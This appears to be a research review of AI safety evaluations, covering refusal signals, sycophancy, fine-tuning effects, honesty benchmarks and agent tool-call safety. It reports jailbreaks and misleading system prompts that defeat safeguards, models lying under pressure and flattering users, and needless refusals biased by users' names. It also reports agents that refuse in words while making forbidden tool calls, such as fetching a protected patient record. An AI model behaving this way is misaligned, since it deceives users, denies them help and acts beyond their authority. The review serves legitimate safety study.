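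According to the literature summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two signals diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the same general structure appears in five model families.

A model can therefore comply with a harmful request for at least two reasons. It may have no internal signal that the request is harmful, or it may have a signal that doesn't lead to a refusal. A compliance rate doesn't distinguish between these, though they call for different training.

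### Sycophancy and refusal in the same models

If refusing is part of a general willingness to disappoint the user, a less sycophantic model should also refuse more harmful requests. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* on three Qwen3.5 base models, the largest with 35 billion parameters.

The researchers found an internal feature that was much more active in flattering answers than in independent ones. They then trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some versions, they added the feature to the model's activity throughout training. Because the feature already supplied some of the sycophancy, training had less of it to build into the weights. When they removed the feature after training, these versions were less sycophantic than versions trained on the same answers without it.

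Sycophancy fell sharply, but refusals of harmful requests didn't rise much. In the largest model, the sycophancy rate fell by 53.5 percentage points and the refusal rate rose by 1.7. In the smallest, the sycophancy rate fell by 43.0 points and the refusal rate fell by 7.1. Adding random features sometimes improved refusals just as much.

The results changed when Wang and colleagues added social pressure to the same 296 harmful requests, in the form of a sentence that expressed praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and urged the model to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers made the models much worse at refusing these versions, but adding the feature during training prevented much of this decline.

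| Qwen3.5 model | Refusals lost through sycophancy training | Refusals recovered with the added feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 7.8 points | 17.6 points |
| 9B | 25.3 points | 14.5 points |
| 35B-A3B | 27.7 points | 26.4 points |

Teaching a model to flatter also weakened its refusals when the user pressed for an answer, which is evidence that safety properties can go together. In the largest model, refusals under pressure improved 4.9 times as much as refusals of plain requests, so a test suite of plain requests would have missed most of the recovery. Some of these model versions came from revised training settings that Wang and colleagues call exploratory, so the sizes of the gains are less certain than the overall pattern.

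### What ordinary fine-tuning does to the scores

Companies and hobbyists often train open chat models further. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured how this affects toxicity. They trained models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples of ordinary tasks such as answering questions and summarising, with no intentionally toxic content. They then tested the models on 2,400 prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts and many of them highly toxic. A hate-speech classifier scored the models' continuations of up to 50 tokens.

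| Model | Base | Chat | Chat, then Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

The developers' training reduced toxicity in all four models. Further training on the Dolly dataset removed most or all of the improvement in three of them, and Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base version. Two of Microsoft's Phi models, which have no public base versions, also became more toxic. Llama 2 was the only model that didn't, and it had started with the highest toxicity score of the chat models. A developer's toxicity score may therefore no longer apply once someone trains the model further, even on harmless data.

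Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular versions that users had modified to refuse less. One based on the Llama 2 chat model had a toxicity rate of 10%, compared with 6.3% for the original. One based on Gemma-2-2B had a rate of 0.8%, hardly more than the original's 0.6%. If that modification worked as intended, refusals contributed little to Gemma's low toxicity.

Training on ordinary data can also make a model comply with more harmful requests without a comparable rise in the toxicity of its replies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, another collection of ordinary instructions. Both models complied with more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench after training on either dataset. The researchers then used Perspective API to score the Dolly-trained models'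 replies to the hate-speech requests they had fulfilled. For Mistral, both average and maximum toxicity rose during training. For Llama, the average changed much less, although the model complied with more harmful requests overall. Some of the replies that counted as compliance were essentially harmless.

The toxicity scores here cover only replies that weren't refusals. If a model fulfils twice as many requests for hate speech and the average toxicity of those replies stays the same, users still see about twice as much hate speech. Measuring users' exposure therefore requires both the compliance rate and the average toxicity of compliant replies.

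The damage also varied with the random seed, and the same model trained on the same data could have a compliance rate of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, the damage was much smaller. This suggests that the new content or style caused most of the damage, rather than retraining itself.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) applied two graders to the same replies from four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The SORRY-Bench grader judged whether a model had complied, and Llama Guard judged whether the reply was harmful. After training on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so the models gave many safe answers that weren't refusals. The two measures often moved in opposite directions for the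 smallest Llama, which became more compliant and less harmful over five rounds of training.

The results also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. Llama Guard was the grader for both.

In some cases the scores didn't measure safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe. The most accurate version had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% for the original model, but much of this increase probably reflects incoherent answers rather than dangerous ones. These are all small models, and larger ones may better keep their ability to hold a conversation. The graders also disagreed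 less as the models got larger.

### Signs of harm deeper in a reply

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a chat model's internal activity still carries information about whether a reply is harmful after the opening words, though research on shallow alignment might suggest otherwise. They tested several families of open chat models, inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at different points in harmful and harmless replies. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of reply apart with over 99.5% accuracy from the activity at that marker. The activity at the reply's own last word was a much poorer guide.

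Zhang and colleagues turned this into a defence. At regular intervals, a program copies the reply so far, inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write a few more words. If those words are a refusal, the program stops the original reply. A faster version uses the classifier instead of generating the extra words.

Researchers tested the defence by making models continue harmful answers that were already up to thousands of tokens long. Without the defence, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases after 500 harmful tokens. A version of the model with the deeper training that Qi and colleagues proposed refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the dataset. With the classifier, the refusal rate was close to 100%, and there were very few false alarms on ordinary tasks. The slower version of the defence raised the refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model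 from 2025, to over 95% after 500 harmful tokens.

The slower version is better evidence because the model writes the refusal itself, whereas a classifier can find information that the model never uses. The slower version worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, although the classifier was still almost perfect, so that model contained the information but didn't reliably use it.

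So alignment is shallow more in what models do than in what they can detect, and developers can build on the signal that already exists. But the experiments covered only harmful content and didn't test whether models have an equally clear signal for their own flattery or false statements.

### From refusals to safe completions

Yuan and colleagues described how OpenAI instead changed the reward for GPT-5, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score. In the invented example above, suppose a stock refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a safe, useful reply scores 1 and 0.7. Their rewards are then 0.2 and 0.7. Even if one in five attempts at a useful reply is unsafe and gets a reward of 0, the average is 0.56, so the stock refusal is no longer the best choice.

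Yuan and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment that gave one model refusal training and an otherwise identical model the new method. They also compared o3, a refusal-trained product, with GPT-5 Thinking, which differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four replies to each.

In the controlled experiment, the new method made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. On openly malicious prompts, overall safety stayed about the same, with a small decline for requests about illegal activity. Safe replies to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because the model explained risks or offered alternatives. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones,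 but the new method may not account for the whole difference.

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI's graders use criteria close to those used in training, so human judgements are a useful check. Yuan and colleagues had outside reviewers compare replies to prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's content policy.

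| | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Helpfulness improves by a large margin in both comparisons. The two models in the controlled comparison differ little in safety, and Yuan and colleagues describe them as matching. OpenAI studied its own models, which are now more than a year old, but the controlled comparison is still the most direct evidence here of how replacing refusals affects a modern chat model.

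The change also makes refusal rates harder to interpret, because a test that only counts refusals would record a safe partial answer as a failure.

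## Independent tests of one model on several properties in conversation

Many differences in training could explain why one model is both less toxic and more honest than another. Outside researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same model on several properties. Any contrast between the results then comes from the properties themselves or from how the tests measure them.

### Refusals that depend on a name

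Llama 2-Chat's toxicity rate on ToxiGen was effectively zero. Chehbouni and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to do well on such benchmarks while keeping the stereotypes in them. To test this, they identified the stereotype in each hateful sentence that ToxiGen's makers had used as an example, then wrote a harmless unfinished sentence on the same theme for the model to complete. A sentence about Arab terrorists on planes became "Mohammed got into the plane to". The new sentences contain no insults and mention no group, though the person's name hints at one.

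The names in the 1,792 prompts covered ten groups, including Muslims, Mexicans and Black Americans, plus White Americans for comparison. Three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and the older Llama 1, which had much less safety training, each completed every prompt three times. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 21,504 outputs by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

| | Answer | Partial or failed answer | Refusal | Harmful refusal | Harmful answer |
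|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 91% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 74% | 4% | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 75% | 5% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 55% | 1% | 35% | 9% | 0% |

A harmful refusal is one whose explanation contains a harmful assumption. For example, when the prompt said that Mohammed had signed up his children for something, the 70B model declined to suggest activities that might promote violence, but it suggested an art class for John's children.

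Safety training removed the openly harmful answers, such as Llama 1's remark that Esther doesn't understand the language because she is a woman and a Jew. In the 7B and 13B models, the share of outputs with any harmful association was half that of Llama 1. In the 70B model, the share was higher, at 9%, and all the harmful associations were in refusals. A toxicity classifier like Meta's rated these polite refusals as harmless.

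Refusals were also very unevenly distributed:

| Llama 2-Chat | Muslim names: refusals | Muslim names: harmful refusals | White names: refusals | White names: harmful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| 13B | 27% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| 70B | 40% | 10% | 26% | 6% |

Counting both kinds of refusal, the 7B model refused 31% of prompts with Muslim names and 2% of those with White names. The 70B model refused far more often overall, which narrowed the gap to 18 percentage points (50% against 32%). Among the Muslim names, the 13B model refused more often for Mohammed, Khadija and Fatima than for Shaheen and Jafar, so it seems to have reacted most to the names people most strongly associate with the group.

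These rates don't apply to ordinary conversation, because every test sentence touches on a stereotype. Names are also an imperfect stand-in for groups, and Chehbouni and colleagues used Llama 2-Chat itself to generate them. Their explanation, that the model overfitted to safety benchmarks, is plausible but unproven. A model that had never been exposed to ToxiGen could behave the same way if its training had made it overcautious about whole subjects. The unequal treatment is clear, though, and it would matter in a product. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of a financial chatbot that refuses to deal with a client called Mohammed.

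### What needless refusals do to a toxicity score

All 1,792 prompts were harmless, so every refusal was a mistake. Llama 2-Chat 70B made this mistake 44% of the time. Needless refusals don't raise a toxicity score, and they can even lower it. Let $r$ be the share of prompts that a model refuses and $t$ the share of its other replies that are toxic. If refusals never count as toxic, the measured rate is

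$$T = (1-r)\,t$$

If 1% of a model's answers are toxic and it answers every prompt, its measured toxicity rate is 1%. If it instead refuses 44% of prompts at random, the rate falls to 0.56%. The model then looks almost twice as safe, although its answers are just as toxic and nearly half of its users get no help.

XSTest, a test suite from 2023, was an early attempt to detect exaggerated caution, using safe prompts that only sound dangerous. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the XSTest paper reported this fault in tests of GPT-4, Mistral and Llama 2, especially in Llama 2. One cause is that safety training can make a model react to individual words instead of the meaning of a request. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill".

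Newer models have improved by refusing less often, according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, which also leaves less room for unequal refusals. But a low average refusal rate could still include a high rate for certain names or subjects, and checking would require a breakdown like the one above.

### One model, eight scores

*DecodingTrust* tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight properties. Its toxicity test used 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic fragments from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations of each. The table gives toxicity probability, which is the share of fragments with at least one toxic continuation.

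| | Non-toxic fragments | Toxic fragments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary system prompt | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4, ordinary system prompt | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, misleading system prompt | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4, misleading system prompt | 100% | 100% |

Under ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were far less toxic than GPT-3 and very similar to each other. Misleading instructions eliminated the whole improvement. GPT-4 scored better than GPT-3.5 on non-toxic fragments under ordinary instructions, but it did slightly worse under misleading instructions, possibly because it followed them more precisely.

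The results on stereotypes followed the same pattern. The researchers asked both models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups. With an ordinary system prompt, each agreed about 1% of the time. With a system prompt that told them to be biased, GPT-3.5 agreed 36% of the time and GPT-4 60%.

Neither model was better on every privacy test. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at protecting personal details mentioned earlier in the conversation (73 out of 100 against 52). It was worse at withholding email addresses from its training data (77 against 84), and much worse at recognising from the wording or subject that something was private (48 against 75). The models might reveal something a user had told them "confidentially" but withhold it if the user had said "in confidence". These differences could not have been predicted from the models' toxicity scores, which were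 nearly identical.

An extended version of *DecodingTrust* added six open models and gave each model one score per property. Higher scores are better for every property, and the toxicity score averages results under ordinary and misleading instructions.

| | Llama 2-Chat 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 80 | 47 | 41 |
| Stereotypes | 98 | 87 | 77 |
| Privacy | 97 | 70 | 66 |
| Fairness of predictions | 100 | 78 | 64 |
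| Unfamiliar inputs | 76 | 74 | 88 |
| Altered wording | 51 | 57 | 64 |
| Misleading examples | 56 | 81 | 78 |
| Moral judgement | 41 | 86 | 77 |

Llama 2-Chat had the best scores for toxicity, stereotypes and privacy, and shared the best score for fairness. The researchers attribute this to Meta's efforts on those properties. These scores are further evidence that safety properties can improve together.

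Some of the lead may come from refusals, however. A model that refuses to respond hasn't agreed with a stereotype or revealed an email address. In one part of the test on unfamiliar inputs, which asks about events after the model's training, the scoring rule rewards refusals explicitly:

$$\text{reliability} = R + (1-R)\,a$$

Here $R$ is the share of questions the model refuses and $a$ is its accuracy on the rest. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, and Llama 2-Chat scored 99.8%. Refusing is sensible when a model can't know the answer, but it would be a fault on questions the model could answer.

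The perfect fairness score is weak evidence too. In that test, a model predicts people's salaries and is scored on how evenly its predictions treat groups such as men and women. A model that predicted the same salary for everyone would get a perfect score, even though its predictions would be useless. Three other open models, none known for careful safety training, also scored 100.

Llama 2-Chat did worst on moral judgement, where it had to give a definite answer. With misleading wording added, it failed to identify immoral acts as immoral about 95% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4 and 20% for GPT-3.5. Refusals could account for some of these failures, because the test counts a reply with no clear answer as an error. By contrast, misleading instructions had almost no effect on Llama 2-Chat's toxicity. On toxic fragments, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.25 with an ordinary system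 prompt and 0.21 with a misleading one, while GPT-4's rose from 0.38 to 0.94.

These models are now three years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the table also shows that summary scores can hide differences between models, which is still a problem. Llama 2-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have very different strengths, yet their averages over the eight properties are almost the same, at 75, 72 and 69. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a more recent dashboard that runs six tests of high-risk behaviour on the same frontier models and ranks them by average score. Anyone choosing a model for a particular job would learn more from the six separate results.

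### Prompts from real chat logs

Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, wanted a test closer to what people type to a chatbot, so they built a test set called TET from over a million real conversations with 25 models. From the first exchange in each conversation, they kept the 6,571 prompts whose replies a hate-speech classifier had flagged. They then had five open models answer these prompts and selected the 2,546 whose answers scored highest on Perspective API for at least one of six kinds of abuse.

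The comparison uses a subset of ToxiGen whose prompts were about as toxic as those in TET. The scores below are average toxicity, rescaled to 0–100.

| | ToxiGen subset | TET | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 5.3 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 11.8 | 23.0 | 11.2 |
| Orca 2 7B | 8.3 | 41.8 | 33.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 18.5 | 53.9 | 35.4 |

All four models were much more toxic on TET than on the ToxiGen subset, and their ranking changed. Orca 2 appeared safer than Llama 2-Chat on the ToxiGen subset but far worse on TET. Orca 2 had no safety RLHF, so the TET ranking fits better with what is known about the models' training.

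Part of the gap arises because Luong and colleagues selected prompts by the worst replies of five models, including Llama 2-Chat, Orca 2 and Zephyr, which inflates those three models' TET scores. ChatGPT 3.5 wasn't one of the five, so its gap is better evidence. The prompts are also extremely unusual. The classifier flagged the first reply in fewer than 1% of the conversations, and TET contains fewer than half of the flagged prompts. TET measures how toxic a model's replies can be with rare, provocative users, and it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users see toxic text.

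Perspective API gave 630 of the prompts low scores on all six kinds of abuse, but Llama 2-Chat 7B replied to 129 of these with text that scored above 0.3 on at least one. Although that threshold is low, a filter on toxic prompts would still miss some prompts that lead to toxic replies. A defensive system prompt worked better in at least one case, roughly halving the toxicity of OpenChat, the most toxic model in the study.

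In OpenAI's own tests, newer models respond more safely to difficult requests from real use.

### Flattery in Gemini models

A model can properly refuse to produce abusive text or help with crimes, but refusal is not the proper response to a prompt that invites flattery. For *The Granularity Gap*, an audit of Google's Gemini models, Keough (2026) wrote 350 prompts in seven categories, each designed to tempt a model into pleasing the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, eight versions of Gemini from three generations (2.0, 2.5 and 3.0) produced 8,830 responses to these prompts, with and without extra instructions. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview then scored each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal, with higher scores being worse.

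The results without extra instructions were as follows. "Pushed back" means that the model refused or offered a legitimate alternative.

| What the user wants | Mean sycophancy | Pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for their intellect or abilities | 3.27 | 57% |
| Approval of a lifestyle choice | 2.32 | 97% |
| Agreement with faulty logic or mathematics | 2.29 | 92% |
| Agreement because they claim authority | 1.98 | 86% |
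| Agreement with a false assumption | 1.94 | 94% |
| Approval of something unethical they did | 1.81 | 100% |
| Help with something unethical | 1.72 | 85% |

The models were least sycophantic when users wanted help with something unethical, though they still went along with about 15% of these proposals. They were by far the most sycophantic when users demanded praise. When one user claimed to have invented a new colour called "Blellow", the model called it a breakthrough and compared the user to Leonardo da Vinci.

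That reply counted as pushing back because the model hadn't agreed to anything harmful. In all, 1,658 responses (19%) counted as pushing back even though they scored 3 or more for sycophancy. The pass-or-fail verdict explained only 29% of the variance in the sycophancy scores. Keough had three other models score a sample of 1,200 responses, and their verdicts explained between 33% and 54%.

The judges' written reasoning helps explain this gap. In 26% of the votes on the sample, the judge remarked that the user hadn't asked for anything harmful. Such remarks appeared in 0.2% of votes on unethical proposals, 28% of votes on demands for praise, and 52% of votes on lifestyle choices.

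Refusal training helps very little when a user asks a model to admire a new colour, because the request isn't harmful. Declining would also be wrong, because the user deserves an answer. A good reply would kindly explain that mixing two colours is fun but not a scientific advance. To learn to write such a reply, a model needs training data that rewards honest opinions over pleasing ones. Training against needless refusals could even make the model more likely to give undeserved praise if it simply rewards doing what a harmless request asks.

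A response with one fault was somewhat more likely to have the others. The correlation was 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness, 0.36 between sycophancy and failure to refuse, and 0.32 between untruthfulness and failure to refuse. This supports the view that safety properties are linked, but the true link may be weaker than these correlations. One judge gave all three scores at the same time, so a bad impression on one could have affected the rest, and 94% of the truthfulness scores were the best possible. The correlations also include responses written under extra instructions, which probably improved several scores at once.

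Newer Gemini models weren't reliably less sycophantic. Without extra instructions, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in Gemini 3.0. When users demanded praise, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flagship of its generation, had the worst score (4.15), and the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the best (2.41).

A short system prompt telling the models to put truth before agreement worked very well, reducing the score for demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28. A longer prompt with a step-by-step reasoning procedure worked less well in seven of the eight models. Every prompt in the audit calls for some resistance, so the results can't show whether the short instruction also makes a model argue with users who are right.

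The exact scores should be treated with some caution, because Keough worked alone and the judge was one of the models under test. Five people, including Keough and three relatives, checked 73 of the responses. Their sycophancy ratings correlated only weakly with the judge's, at 0.23, although Keough had picked responses on which the judge was undecided. The contrast between praise and unethical proposals is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on these details, but small differences between models might.

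### Lying under pressure

Tests such as TruthfulQA mostly measure whether a model knows the facts. A model can know the facts and still state a falsehood, and a model that repeats a misconception it has learned isn't lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two by comparing a model's statement with its own belief. The test has 1,500 examples and works in three steps:

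1. The model gets a task that creates pressure to say something false, such as writing a favourable press statement.
2. In separate conversations, it answers neutral questions about the same fact. If its answers are consistent, they count as its belief, $B$.
3. Another language model extracts the claim, $S$, from the text written under pressure. If $S \neq B$, the model has lied.

Suppose the press statement would sound better if the US poverty rate in 2020 had been under 5%. If a model writes that the rate was under 5% but says 11.4% when asked neutrally, that is a lie. It doesn't count against the model if it avoids giving a figure, which is evasion, or if its neutral answers contradict each other, since it then has no belief to lie about.

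The final column below, calculated from the other results, gives the share of lies among cases where the model was clearly honest or clearly lying.

| | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 26.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |

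Llama 2-Chat, with its near-perfect toxicity score, also had one of the lower rates of lying among the 30 or so models in the study, but this is a weaker example of safety properties going together than it first appears. It lied about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but was honest far less often. Its beliefs were correct in only 41% of cases, compared with 82% for Claude, so its low rate of lying probably partly reflects ignorance. When it made a clear statement on something it had a belief about, it lied nearly half the time.

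On this test, refusal training helps only with prompts that ask outright for a falsehood, which a model can properly decline. According to Scale Labs, which hosts the leaderboard, these make up about half of the prompts on disinformation and 15% to 25% of most other types. The rest present a legitimate task and leave the model to decide what to say. For example, a company is entitled to a press statement, so the right response is to write an accurate one.

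A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 49 Superintelligence Strategy* objected that the failures may not be lies and may only show that capable models are good at playing whatever role the prompt implies. Ren and colleagues had tested a similar possibility by taking GPT-4o out of its role after each response and asking whether what it had written was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's classification in 84% of cases. The model could therefore usually tell that its statement was false, which fits both deliberate deception and role-play, and in either case readers of the press statement get false information.

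Newer models do much better. *Smarter models lie less*, an online post about the leaderboard, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking, a model from 2025, avoided lying in 95% of cases, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the benchmark is close to saturation. The post also points out that the leaderboard counts any response that isn't a lie as a success, so a model could raise its score by becoming more evasive without being honest more often.

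The prompts may also favour newer models. According to Scale Labs, the people who wrote them were trying to make particular models lie, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Later models may have different weaknesses that these prompts don't test. The fall in lying from 27% to 5% is still too large to dismiss, but new prompts, written to make current models lie and scored by the share of honest answers, would test their honesty much better.

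## Experiments that move from text to action

When a chat model writes a scam email, the harm is in the text, so withholding the text prevents the harm. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, a position paper by Li and Zhao (2026), argues that refusal training therefore suits chatbots much better than agents, which are models that act through tool calls. Whether an agent's payment or deletion is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, and the task itself is often legitimate.

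For example, a user asks an assistant with access to their online storage to send Dana the September invoice. The assistant could share that file, the folder it is in, or the whole account. In all three cases it can truthfully reply that Dana now has the invoice, and a toxicity scorer would not flag the reply. Refusing would protect the other files, but Dana wouldn't get the invoice.

Li and Zhao write $A$ for the authority the user has granted and $\text{auth}(a)$ for the authority that action $a$ uses. The action stays within bounds if

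$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

A good action has to do what the user wanted without following an attacker's instructions, such as ones hidden in a web page. A refusal rate measures only how often the model declined, so it can't distinguish sharing the one file a user asked for from sharing the whole folder.

The example supports this part of the argument, but not the stronger claim that training can't make actions safe because the model isn't shown what the user has authorised. Anyone who reads the request about the invoice can tell that Dana should get one file. In other cases, such as whether a manager has approved a payment, the information is missing unless someone provides it. The stronger claim is therefore probably true of some actions and false of others.

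Most experiments test a simpler case, in which the model should just refuse the request. If refusals learned in chat carried over fully to tool use, models would handle these requests well.

### The same request in chat and with tools

The most direct test, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), uses 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request appears as a chat prompt without tools, a normal prompt with tools, and a prompt with tools that adds jailbreak-style pressure.

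The models had five tools in each field, for tasks such as placing a trade, retrieving a patient's record or changing a grade. Each tool had one rule defining a forbidden action, for a total of 20 rules. A call could break a rule by, for example, requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval. A program checked the calls against these rules, and Claude Opus 5 judged whether the text replies were refusals.

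The main measure, conditioned divergence, covers only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of 384 harmful requests (75.3%) in chat. When it had tools and a normal prompt, it made an unsafe tool call on 150 of those 289 requests, a divergence of 51.9%.

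The last column below, calculated from the other results, shows the rate of unsafe calls on requests the model had not refused in chat.

| | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal, normal prompt | Unsafe call after chat refusal, pressure | Unsafe call without chat refusal, normal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 29% | 35% | 41% |
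| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

The five models refused 44% to 76% of harmful requests in chat. Under normal prompting, 10% to 52% of the refused requests still led to an unsafe call. Pressure made this clearly worse only for Qwen and Mistral.

Every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on the others. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was less than half as high on the refused requests, while the difference for Qwen was small. But chat refusal rates are a poor basis for choosing between models. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, yet Qwen made unsafe calls on more than twice as many of the requests it had refused.

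In one case, a user asked Gemma to "quietly pull" a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma refused, cited privacy law and asked for the patient's ID. In the same turn it wrote a call for the protected record of patient 12345, an ID the user had never mentioned. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without running them, but a product that runs every call its model writes would have tried to fetch the record.

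Explicit safety instructions in the system prompt reduced divergence in all five models compared with a neutral system prompt. Divergence fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Qwen's rate is still far too high for a model with access to medical records.

The study has three main limits. The prompts with tools name specific tools, unlike the chat prompts, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Command R looks safe partly because it rarely uses tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On benign requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama. False alarms are a smaller concern, because the rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs.

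### What the models' internal activity explains

Gupta and colleagues also measured the refusal direction, the internal pattern linked to refusals. In four of the five models, harmful requests activated it less when tools were available. The fifth, Llama, showed no clear change.

In all five models, activity tended to be weaker in runs with an unsafe call. In a random pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run had the weaker activity 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A monitoring system could use weak activity as a warning sign.

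To test whether the weaker activity causes the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its level in the matching chat prompt. This eliminated 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models'. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling a tool. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

Strengthening the pattern further could remove nearly all unsafe calls, but doing so also stopped most legitimate tool use or turned the output into gibberish. Smaller increases were more useful. One reduced Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing its tool use on benign ones.

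The refusal direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how carefully it acts. This fits Li and Zhao's point that refusal is all or nothing, but it explains only part of the gap between chat and tool use. The measurements also have problems. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, the opposite of what should happen if it causes their refusals. Llama's starting rate of unsafe calls varied from 29% in the main test to 61% in the resetting experiment, so its result is less certain.

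### Refusing and acting in the same run

Larger commercial models have the same problem to varying degrees. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), by independent researchers, tested six leading models from February 2026 in six regulated fields. It scored the text and tool calls from the same run, so each mismatch means the model refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used a jailbreak, such as a false claim of authority, so the results show how models behave under attack more than in ordinary use.

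| | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety instructions | No tool call at all, neutral prompt | Refused in text but made a forbidden call, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 22% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 19% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 14% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 7% | 4% |

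Most models made a forbidden call without refusing much more often than they refused and made the call in the same run. GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, it refused in 266 runs but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. Safety instructions helped all six models, but 219 of the runs with those instructions, about 5%, still combined a refusal with a forbidden call.

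A refusal may still prevent some harm when it doesn't match the model's tool call. The tool call comes before the final reply, so a model may look up private data and then refuse to reveal it. That is better than revealing the data, although the model still shouldn't have made the query. If the tool sends money instead, a later refusal doesn't stop the transfer.

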